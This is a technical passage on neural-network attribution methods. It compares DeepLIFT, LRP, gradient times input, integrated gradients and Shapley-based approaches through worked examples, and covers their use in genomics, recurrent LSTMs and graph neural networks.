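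In the minimum example, $\Delta x^+ = 3$ and $\Delta x^- = -1$. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so $\Delta y^+ = 2.5$. The negative part has no effect if it is added first and lowers the output by 1 if it is added second, so $\Delta y^- = -0.5$. So $i_1$ contributes $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ to the minimum, and $i_2$ also contributes 0.5.

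Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale answer misleading, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider the choice between it and an equal split somewhat subjective. They discuss the same function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients. Their method also gives all the credit to the smaller input, which is the only one whose small changes affect the output.

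On the small network, RevealCancel assigns 1.5 of $h_1$ to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$, and swaps these values for $h_2$. The totals are $3 \times 1.5 + 0.5 = 5$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times (-0.5) - 1.5 = -3$ for $x_2$.

These are also the Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs can change from their reference values to their actual ones. If $x_1$ changes first, the output rises from 0 to 6, and if it changes second, the output rises from −2 to 2. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these increases, 6 and 4, which is 5.

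The agreement is exact because each hidden neuron has one positive and one negative input. RevealCancel averages over the order in which the positive and negative groups are added, but it divides credit proportionally within each group. In the saturated network with $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 0.5$, both inputs are in the same group, so RevealCancel gives them 0.86 and 0.14, while their Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25.

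RevealCancel can also assign contributions to inputs when a neuron's output doesn't change from its reference. Suppose a ReLU receives 2 and −3, with a reference of zero. Its output is still zero, so Rescale gives both inputs a contribution of zero, but RevealCancel gives 1 to the first and −1 to the second. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that Rescale is the better choice if the inputs to an inactive neuron are only noise.

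### Turning one digit into another

For their 2017 experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST that classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They tested whether contributions could identify the pixels that distinguish one digit from another. For an image of an 8 and a target class such as 3 or 6, they subtracted each pixel's contribution to the target class from its contribution to "8". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. They used 1,000 images of the original class and a reference of zero, the background value.

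RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems on MNIST, so the two failures that motivated DeepLIFT can't explain its lead here.

The test suits DeepLIFT, though, because erasing a pixel returns it to the background value, which is also DeepLIFT's reference. A blank pixel does not differ from the reference, so it can't receive a contribution. Bach and colleagues had found that blank paper was strong evidence for some digits, but a zero reference hides this evidence.

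### Simulated DNA

In the second experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues used simulated DNA, so they knew which parts of each sequence mattered. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. The simulation generated random sequences of 200 letters, with probabilities of 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G, and inserted up to three instances of the motif for each of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks, which were to detect GATA1, TAL1, and the presence of both. The reference contained the expected frequency of each letter at every position.

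For each test sequence, they took the five best matches to each motif and compared each match's strength with the total contribution of its letters. A good method should give TAL1 high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task. For the joint task, it should give both motifs high scores, and higher ones when both are present.

Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input's difference from the reference, gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 task and did not show that the motifs work together. Scores from gradient times input jumped once a match reached a log-odds score of about 7, then barely changed for stronger matches, as expected from the threshold example. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale gave some strong TAL1 matches zero or negative scores for the joint task even though the sequence contained both motifs, but RevealCancel did not.

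Using Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer gave the cleanest results. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, so input to an inactive one is probably noise. On MNIST, however, using RevealCancel throughout had worked best. The best combination of rules therefore depended on the task, and researchers working with real DNA have no list of inserted motifs to help them choose it.

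A comparison on other DNA networks was less favourable to DeepLIFT. *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks* tested DeepLIFT, saliency maps and its own method on networks trained with experimental data. All three usually located the motif of CTCF, a protein that binds DNA. For nucleosomes, the spools around which DNA winds, the network had learned a preference for certain letters spaced ten positions apart, and the new method detected this pattern better than DeepLIFT. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it shows that a method that works on compact motifs may not work as well on weak, spread-out patterns.

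### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to DeepLIFT and LRP because both violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Their example uses these two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

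If $x_1$ is at least 1, the inner expressions are identical, and if it is smaller, both outputs are zero. The networks therefore give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) both return 1.

With a zero reference, the weighted sum in the outer ReLU of $f$ rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0.5, so Rescale gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. In $g$, the weighted sum rises from 0 to 1, the multiplier is 1, and the contributions are 2 and −1. The contributions differ because of the threshold's position, which halves the contributions of both inputs in $f$ but affects only $x_1$ in $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

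Sundararajan and colleagues say the violation occurs because the chain rule fails for finite differences. The rule does hold with a single intermediate quantity, because the middle difference cancels. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs and applies the same average slope to all of them. RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both $f$ and $g$, but it also works neuron by neuron and can't guarantee agreement for other pairs.

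How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Training could end at either set of weights by chance, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for explanations to depend on which one it reaches. Their objection is strong if a doctor wants to know which symptoms affected a prediction, but weaker if a researcher wants to know how a particular network computes its answer, since $f$ and $g$ compute it differently.

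The effect can be drastic for the z+ rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested VGG-19 on grids of images, with the score for each class connected to only one cell of the grid. Adding two neurons to one layer left the function unchanged but moved almost all the relevance to cells that could not influence the score. This happens because the z+ rule ignores negative contributions. DeepLIFT keeps them, so the same manipulation does not directly apply to it. DeepLIFT was also the exception in the study by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, because its heatmaps depended on later layers.

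### Choosing the reference

DeepLIFT's results depend on the reference at least as much as on the rules. These are the Rescale contributions for the small network at the input (1, 2):

| Reference | Output at the reference | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 4.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

All three rows are correct, but each explains the difference from a different reference. An input that equals its reference value always gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it.

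Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure the difference against, which in practice requires knowledge of the subject. They also suggest using several references when no single one is convincing.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) described DeepLIFT as a fast way to approximate Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then introduced Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule, using the average input as the reference. The resulting Shapley values are exact if the features are independent and the model is linear, so exactness is not guaranteed for deep networks, which are nonlinear.

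Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, corrected this by averaging the explanations instead of the references:

$$\phi(f, x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b \in D} \phi(f, x, x^b),$$

where $D$ is a set of reference inputs and $\phi(f, x, x^b)$ contains the contributions relative to one of them. A single ReLU shows the difference. For an input of 1 and references of −2 and 2, the contributions are 1 and −1, which average to 0. The average reference is 0, and using it gives a contribution of 1.

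Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a CIFAR-10 network with 75.56% accuracy. With an all-black reference, black pixels received little credit even where they seemed important to the picture. With 1,000 random training images as references, dark pixels received much more credit.

Chen and colleagues' medical example shows how the choice of reference changes the question an explanation answers. They explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. With the general population as the reference, his age and sex mattered most. With other older men as the reference, sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. In a removal test, references drawn from older men did better than references drawn from everyone, but the test replaced values with the mean for older men, which favours references from that group.

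DeepSHAP remains an approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's estimates as biased because DeepLIFT uses the chain rule to combine local approximations. DASP is less biased, but it needs at least as many model runs as there are input features, while DeepLIFT needs a fixed number for each reference.

### Regulatory genomics

DeepLIFT has found its most lasting use in genomics, where networks take a DNA sequence and predict, for example, where a protein will bind. Biologists want to know which letters led to the prediction. The same letters in a different order serve as a reference, which is a more natural choice than any available for a photograph.

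In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues still used a reference of zeros, after adjusting the first layer's weights so that zero corresponded to the average over the four DNA letters. Their first DNA network had to recognise sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the published example, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA.

The 2017 paper also tried shuffled copies of each sequence as references, and this has become common. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, which predicts where proteins bind to plant DNA, uses a dinucleotide shuffle. This reorders the letters but keeps the number of each pair of neighbouring letters, so the reference has the same local composition as the original sequence but usually not its motifs. A contribution then measures the effect of the arrangement rather than of, for example, a high proportion of G and C. If the network relies on that proportion,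 the contributions do not show it, because the reference has the same proportion.

Contributions are computed for one sequence at a time, but biologists want patterns that recur across thousands of sequences. To find them, programs extract seqlets, which are short stretches of letters with high contributions, and match or group them into motifs. Shrikumar and others described one such program, TF-MoDISco, in 2018. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) presents a newer toolkit that also does this.

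Schreiber used the toolkit to compare two networks that predict binding of the protein MYC. BPNet's predictions depended almost entirely on the MYC motif, while Beluga's also relied on many motifs associated with accessible DNA. The networks had apparently learned different rules for the same task, a difference that their predictions alone would not reveal.

Extracting seqlets is still error-prone. Schreiber inserted the MYC motif CACGTG into 100 random sequences and computed contributions with BPNet. Both his method and a reimplementation of TF-MoDISco's first step found additional seqlets outside the inserted motif. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the network may have responded to motifs that occurred by chance. TF-MoDISco is also permissive at this stage because its later steps discard poor candidates.

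Software faults are harder to notice. DeepLIFT programs replace the usual backward pass at every nonlinear operation, and find these operations by looking up each layer in an internal list. Schreiber reports that common programs return wrong contributions without warning if a network contains an operation missing from the list or uses the same activation layer more than once.

The convergence delta is the gap between the sum of the contributions and the actual difference in output. It should be zero apart from rounding, so a larger value is a warning sign. In Schreiber's test, Captum, a general explanation package, had no easy way to register a custom operation in the output layer of a genomic network. Tangermeme lets users register such operations and warns them when the delta is too large.

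Programs can also give different results when none of them has a bug. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compared six packages in 2023 and found that shap, Lundberg and Lee's software, treats max pooling differently from Captum and innsight, which changes the DeepSHAP results. Only two of the six, deeplift and innsight, offered RevealCancel. Packages such as shap modify one operation at a time, but RevealCancel depends on which positive and negative contributions entered that operation. At the time, users of Captum and shap therefore could not apply the rule that had found both motifs in the simulated DNA.

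A small convergence delta would not reveal the difference. For the minimum of 3 and 1, Rescale assigns 0 and 1 to the inputs, while RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to each, and the delta is zero in both cases.

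## The link to gradient times input, 2016 to 2018

On the small network, LRP-0 and gradient times input both gave 7 and −5. Two papers from 2016 proved that the two methods agree in every ReLU network. A year later, a group in Zurich extended the result to LRP-ε and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, and showed that both can be computed by an ordinary backward pass with one factor replaced.

### The proof

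Let $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ be the weighted sum of neuron $k$, and let LRP-0 keep the bias in its denominator, as Bach and colleagues did. The claim is that every neuron in every layer has the relevance

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

At the output this is true because the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for all neurons $k$ in some layer. Inserting it into the LRP-0 rule gives, for the layer below,

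$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ is on, because then $a_k = z_k$, and 0 if it is off. It therefore equals the ReLU's derivative at $z_k$, and the sum is the chain rule for $\partial f/\partial a_j$. So the claim holds for the layer below and, by induction, for the input.

Shrikumar and colleagues gave the first version of this argument in their 2016 DeepLIFT paper, where they followed relevance through two layers and showed that the denominator in the middle cancels. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved the result by induction, treating each bias as an extra input neuron whose value is always 1. Both proofs cover max pooling if the largest input gets all the relevance, since the gradient also goes entirely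 to that input.

The cancellation also limits LRP-0's instability. If contributions of 1.01 and −1 give a neuron an activation of 0.01, LRP-0 turns a relevance of 1 into messages of 101 and −100. But the neuron has a relevance of 1 only if the derivative of the output with respect to its activation is 100. If the derivative is 1, the neuron's relevance is 0.01 and the messages are 1.01 and −1. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that computing gradient times input avoids the small denominators. The messages can still blow up if the layers above use a different rule.

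Their 2017 paper describes LRP and gradient times input as equivalent "within a scaling factor". The factor is 1 if LRP starts from the score $f$. If LRP instead starts from a probability $p$ and skips the final sigmoid, the factor is $p/f$.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too general. The proof requires $a_k/z_k$ to equal the derivative, so each linear piece must lie on a line through the origin. The ReLU meets this condition, as does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant. The condition fails for a function that rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $z = 3$, its derivative is 0 but the ratio is $\tfrac13$.

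### Replacing the derivative by a ratio

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the ratio instead of requiring it to equal the derivative. Let $g$ be the activation function. A backward pass computes a number $D_j$ for each neuron, starting with 1 at the output:

$$D_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,s_k\,D_k.$$

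With $s_k = g'(z_k)$, this is the usual gradient. Other choices of $s_k$ give other attribution methods, once each $D_i$ at the input has been multiplied by the input or by its difference from the reference. For tanh at $z = 3$, the choices differ a lot:

| Method | Factor $s$ | Multiply $D_i$ by | tanh at $z = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $g'(z)$ | $x_i$ | 0.0099 |
| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | $g(z)/z$ | $x_i$ | 0.33 |
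| Rescale, $\bar z = 0$ | $\big(g(z) - g(\bar z)\big)/(z - \bar z)$ | $x_i - \bar x_i$ | 0.33 |
| Rescale, $\bar z = 1$ | the same | $x_i - \bar x_i$ | 0.12 |

Here $\bar x$ is the reference input and $\bar z$ is the weighted sum it produces. The proof for LRP-ε is the induction above, without the last step. The proof for Rescale is short because the ratio is DeepLIFT's multiplier, which already has a chain rule.

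A single neuron that computes $\tanh(x)$ shows why the factor matters. At $x = 3$ its output is 0.995, but gradient times input assigns $x$ only 0.03, because the curve is almost flat there. The ratio of output to input, 0.33, is the average slope between 0 and 3, and multiplying it by the input assigns $x$ the whole 0.995. So on a tanh network LRP has much of DeepLIFT's protection against saturation, without an explicit reference.

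The ratio $g(z)/z$ is an average slope only if $g(0) = 0$. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and about −50 at $z = -0.01$, although its derivative never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smoothed ReLU that is also positive at zero), concentrating the relevance on a few pixels. They suspect that these large ratios were the cause.

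### When the methods coincide

These conditions are enough for two methods to give the same heatmap on every input:

| Methods | Activation function | Biases | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 and gradient times input | ReLU | any, if in the denominator | none needed |
| LRP-0 and Rescale | $g(0) = 0$, e.g. ReLU or tanh | none | zero |
| Rescale and gradient times input | ReLU | none | zero |

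The second row holds because a zero input to a network without biases produces zeros in every layer, so $\bar z$ and $g(\bar z)$ drop out of the Rescale factor. These terms don't drop out if the network has biases. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* reports the result without this condition, but DeepLIFT's threshold example, the ReLU with a bias of −10, shows that the result can fail when there are biases.

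Two methods can also agree on one input by coincidence. In a ReLU network with biases, Rescale with a zero reference matches gradient times input whenever no neuron switches on or off between the reference and the input. Ancona and colleagues show that on a linear model, all these methods agree with one another, with integrated gradients, and with the effect of setting each input to zero.

The equivalence in the first row fails when the stabiliser $\varepsilon$ is not close to zero. The factor for an active ReLU is then $z/(z + \varepsilon)$, which is near 1 for strongly active neurons and near 0 for barely active ones. Ancona and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so their equivalence does not cover the setting $\varepsilon = 100$ that Bach and colleagues used on photographs.

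### Relevance lost to biases

Treating each bias as an input neuron, as Kindermans and colleagues do, makes it possible to say exactly where the missing relevance goes. The bias of neuron $k$ contributes $b_k$ to the weighted sum, so it receives the message $b_k R_k/z_k$. In a ReLU network this equals $b_k\,\partial f/\partial z_k$, and the full account of the score is

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}.$$

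The heatmap shows only the first sum. Suppose the small network has a bias of 0.5 on $h_1$ and −0.5 on $h_2$. At the input (1, 2), the hidden neurons are now 1.5 and 0.5, and the score doubles from 2 to 4. Both neurons are still on, so the derivatives are unchanged and the heatmap still assigns 7 and −5 to the inputs, a total of 2. The other 2 comes from the biases. The bias on $h_1$ contributes $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and the bias on $h_2$ contributes $-0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$, which is positive because the bias reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the score.

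Conventions differ on how to handle this. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) counts the bias in the denominator and nowhere else, so its share simply vanishes. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) accordingly calls conservation exact only up to what the biases and the stabiliser absorb. Leaving the bias out of the denominator hands its share to the inputs, and DeepLIFT moves part of it into the output at the reference. For the small network with biases, the results are:

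| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Rest of the score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, or LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator | 7 | −5 | 2 | 2 on the biases |
| LRP-0 with the bias left out | 9.5 | −5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rescale, zero reference | 6.5 | −4 | 2.5 | 1.5, the output at the reference |

The rule in the second row conserves the score, but it no longer equals gradient times input, and the instability now affects the results. If a neuron has contributions of 1.01 and −1 and a bias of 1, its activation is 1.01, but the denominator without the bias is 0.01. With a derivative of 1 at this neuron, the messages are 102 and −101. When the bias is kept in the denominator, the messages are 1.01 and −1, and the bias receives 1.

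I would not call any of the three rows wrong, since a bias is part of the network and not of the input.

### One backward pass in code

Deep learning software computes gradients by the chain rule and lets users replace the derivative of a single operation. Ancona and colleagues published a five-line replacement for TensorFlow that multiplies the incoming gradient by the activation's output and divides it by the activation's input $z$ plus ε. Running the standard gradient function and multiplying the result by the network's input then gives LRP-ε, with no special code for linear or convolutional layers. Their version adds ε without the sign of $z$, so unlike the original rule, it divides by zero when $z = -ε$.

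In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues knew of no LRP software that ran on graphics processors, so they used gradient times input instead. Because of the equivalence, their comparisons of gradient times input with DeepLIFT on digits and DNA also apply to LRP-0, but not to LRP-αβ.

If a network multiplies neurons together, replacing the activation's derivative does not guarantee that the attributions sum to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At the input (3, 2) with a zero reference, the output rises from 0 to 4, but Rescale in this form assigns 4 to each input, a total of 8. The product rule in the first DeepLIFT paper would give each input 2. The error arises because this form of Rescale keeps the product's ordinary derivative. Later work on attention layers also modifies the gradient at products.

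LRP-αβ does not fit the scheme either. It treats positive and negative contributions differently inside the weighted sum, so no single factor per neuron can reproduce it.

### Noise and the other rules

Kindermans and colleagues saw the equivalence as partly favorable to LRP-0. For any one input, a ReLU network computes the same result as a linear function, and LRP-0 decomposes exactly that function. But they worried that LRP-0 treats everything in the input as signal, so noise in a pixel contributes directly to that pixel's relevance.

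An experiment on MNIST used a network with 200 hidden neurons and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 to pixel values between 0 and 1. Without noise, LRP-0 gave crisp heatmaps, partly because blank pixels are zero. With more noise, the heatmaps got worse, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. The results were judged by eye, and the paper called the evaluation preliminary.

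In deep networks, the gradient is a source of noise. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues blame "shattered" gradients, which change erratically between nearby inputs, and say propagation methods avoid this problem. That can't be true of LRP-0 on a ReLU network, because LRP-0 multiplies the same gradient by the input. They also object that gradient times input amounts to a Taylor expansion around a point near the origin, far from the image, which produces spurious negative relevance. That objection applies to LRP-0 too, as does the result from the critique of deep Taylor decomposition that constant root points lead back to the gradient.

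Ancona and colleagues measured the problem by removing random sets of inputs and checking whether the sum of their relevances predicted the change in the output. For each of about a thousand examples per data set, they drew 100 sets of each size and set the inputs in each set to zero. On a shallow, almost linear network for film reviews, all the methods predicted the change nearly perfectly. On Inception V3, a deep image network, gradient times input, LRP-ε, Rescale and integrated gradients all often got the sign of the change wrong, and their heatmaps were visibly noisy. Rescale averages slopes, but this did not solve the problem at that depth.

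Some of LRP's lead over gradient heatmaps in the 2015 region perturbation test on photographs may have come from multiplying by the input. One of the variants tested was LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which should be close to gradient times input on a ReLU network because of the equivalence. The gradient heatmaps in the test did not include that multiplication.

LRP's claim to be a separate method therefore rests on its other rules, and these do behave differently. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) proves that if LRP-αβ starts with a relevance of 1 and passes through $t$ layers, the positive relevances sum to at most

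$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t,$$

and the negative ones to no less than $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$. For the original small network with $\beta = 1$ and a score of 2, the limits are 16 and −8, and the actual sums are 10 and −8. The weights do not appear in these limits, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient grows with them. The paper compares the effect to gradient clipping, which caps large gradients.

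A limit on size does not make a heatmap faithful, though. In the same paper's removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the heatmaps did worse when β was too high. Blücher and colleagues give better evidence of faithfulness in their comparison on a ResNet-50, where LRP scored far above gradient times input.

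## Recurrent, graph, similarity and clustering models, from 2017

The LRP rules divide a weighted sum, in which each input has its own term. Many models also multiply computed values by each other, and some, such as clustering algorithms, have no layers to propagate through. A product is hard to divide because if a neuron computes 2 × 3 = 6, setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6, so either factor could be credited with all of it. Conservation only requires the two shares to sum to 6. From 2017 onwards, researchers in Berlin and elsewhere worked out rules for four kinds of model with these difficulties, and each time they had to make a choice that conservation does not settle.

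### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carries information forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory), then the standard type for text, keeps this information in memory cells. The content of a cell at step $t$ is

$$c_t = i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1},$$

where $z_t$ is a signal computed from the current word and the previous output. The input gate $i_t$ and the forget gate $f_t$ are neurons with values between 0 and 1. They control how much of the signal enters the cell and how much of the old content stays.

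LRP can divide relevance among the terms of the sum as usual, but its usual rule doesn't cover the two products, each of which multiplies a signal by a gate. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the layer above and receives little relevance to pass to the signal.

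Other splits are possible. For a gate of 0.5, a signal of −0.4 and a product with a relevance of 1, four rules give:

| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional to the values | 5 | −4 |
| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule is unstable because it divides by the sum of two numbers that the network multiplies, and that sum can be close to zero.

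*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* supports the first rule with a Taylor expansion. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums of the gate and the signal, $\sigma$ the sigmoid and $c$ a constant. The relevance of the product is then modelled as

$$R = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c.$$

A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has $z_s = 0$. The derivative with respect to $z_g$ contains the factor $\tanh(z_s)$, which is zero there, so the gate receives no relevance whichever root is chosen. In deep Taylor decomposition of a ReLU neuron, by contrast, the shares depend on the root. The signal's share is less exact than the gate's. At $z_s = 3$, the nearest root gives the signal $3\,\sigma(z_g)\,c$, about three times the available relevance. This mismatch disappears if the network uses the identity or a ReLU instead of tanh.

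The chapter also compared the four rules on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. The test deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. In sentences the network had classified correctly, the test deleted the most relevant words first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, it deleted the least relevant words first, which should raise accuracy. The signal-takes-all rule did about as well as occlusion on the correctly classified sentences and better than gradient times input. The other three rules did hardly better than random deletion.

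A second test used arithmetic, where the right answer is known. The LSTM had a single memory cell and learned to add two numbers hidden among distractors in a sequence. A good explanation should give each of the two numbers a relevance that rises in line with its value, and give the distractors nothing. These are averages over 50 trained networks:

| Rule | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
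|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Equal shares | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Absolute values | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

When the task was to subtract the second number from the first, the correlations should have been close to 1 for the first number and close to −1 for the second. Only signal-takes-all and gradient times input achieved this. Occlusion had correlations of 0.99 and −0.69, and put only 25% of its relevance on the two numbers. Signal-takes-all therefore did better than the other product rules on the arithmetic tests, but the tests give no reason to prefer LRP to gradient times input. Signal-takes-all also did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the larger networks stored some of the numbers in their gates.

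Signal-takes-all can miss a relevant input when a gate carries information. In one game, an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only if it has already picked up a moneybag. A modified LSTM predicted the final reward from the sequence of events, using the moneybag to open its input gate. Signal-takes-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, while the proportional and equal rules both gave the moneybag relevance. The Taylor argument for ignoring the gate did not apply to this LSTM because its signal was also a sigmoid, so neither factor could reach zero.

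If the signal depends only on the current item, LRP multiplies an item's relevance by the forget gate's value at every later step. With gates of 0.9, an item read 20 steps earlier keeps 12% of the relevance it would otherwise have. This is appropriate because the item's contribution to the memory cell has shrunk by the same factor.

The product rule also matters for other methods. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) consider Ancona and colleagues' LRP results on recurrent networks inconclusive because those results used the ordinary gradient to handle products. They also cite a study by Poerner and colleagues in which DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, combined with signal-takes-all, matched LRP. Attention layers in language models also contain products, and later versions of LRP had to divide relevance between the factors.

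### Walks through a graph

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule. In each layer, every node adds up the values of its neighbours and itself, and a small neural network turns the total into the node's new value:

$$Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = \mathcal{C}_t(Z_t).$$

Here $H_t$ contains the values of all nodes after layer $t$, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the small network, and $\Lambda$ is a matrix of the connections between nodes.

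A graph neural network uses the graph's connection matrix $\Lambda$ at every layer, whereas an image network receives the image only at the first. A graph network with three layers therefore multiplies three connections together along each path. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that relevances for single nodes in the first layer miss these products. In one of their tasks, every node starts with the value 1, so the prediction depends entirely on the connections.

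A chain of three nodes, A–B–C, illustrates the problem. Each node starts at 1, each layer adds the values of a node's neighbours to its own, and the output is the sum over all nodes after two layers. The first layer gives 2, 3 and 2, the second gives 5, 7 and 5, and the output is 17. Ordinary LRP assigns 5 to A, 7 to B and 5 to C. But removing B lowers the output by 15, to 2, because A and C then receive only their own values.

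GNN-LRP, from Schnake and colleagues, assigns relevance to walks instead. A walk lists the node the information occupies at each layer, such as A, B, C or A, A, B. The chain has 17 possible walks, each with a relevance of 1. All but two (A, A, A and C, C, C) visit B, which accounts for the 15. Adding up the walks' relevances by first node gives back 5, 7 and 5, so the node relevances summarize the walks.

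The rule for a standard graph network is close to ordinary LRP. Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the neurons inside them, with $\lambda_{JK}$ for the connection between nodes $J$ and $K$ and $h_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$:

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w_{jk}^{\uparrow}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w_{j'k}^{\uparrow}}\; R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\uparrow} = w + \gamma \max(0, w).$$

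The sum runs only over the neurons of one node $K$, so the relevance stays tied to the sequence of nodes it has passed through. The modified weights $w^{\uparrow}$ are those of LRP-γ, which equals LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

Scoring every walk takes a lot of computation. A network with $T$ layers on $n$ nodes can have $n^{T+1}$ walks, and the basic procedure needs a separate pass for each. With 20 fully connected nodes and three layers, it needs 160,000 passes. Schnake and colleagues suggest grouping nodes first and expanding only the most relevant groups. Later work avoids listing the walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* adds up all walks inside a chosen part of the graph, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* finds the most relevant walks in polynomial instead of exponential time. The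 search is exact for walks between neurons and approximate for walks between nodes.

Schnake and colleagues adapted pixel flipping to nodes in two tests. One started with an empty graph and added nodes in the order that should raise the output fastest. The other removed nodes in the order that should change the output least. They ran both on a network that processes sentences as grammatical trees and on the image network VGG-16, which they treated as a graph whose nodes are positions in a 14 by 14 grid.

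| Method | Sentences, adding | Sentences, removing | VGG-16, adding | VGG-16, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 20.05 | 20.12 | 14.04 | 6.05 |
| Walks with γ = 0 | 19.95 | 20.72 | 12.03 | 7.78 |
| Node relevances from LRP | 19.58 | 21.16 | 13.18 | 6.67 |
| GNNExplainer | 20.23 | 20.37 | – | – |
| Random order | 15.27 | 22.89 | 7.90 | 11.47 |

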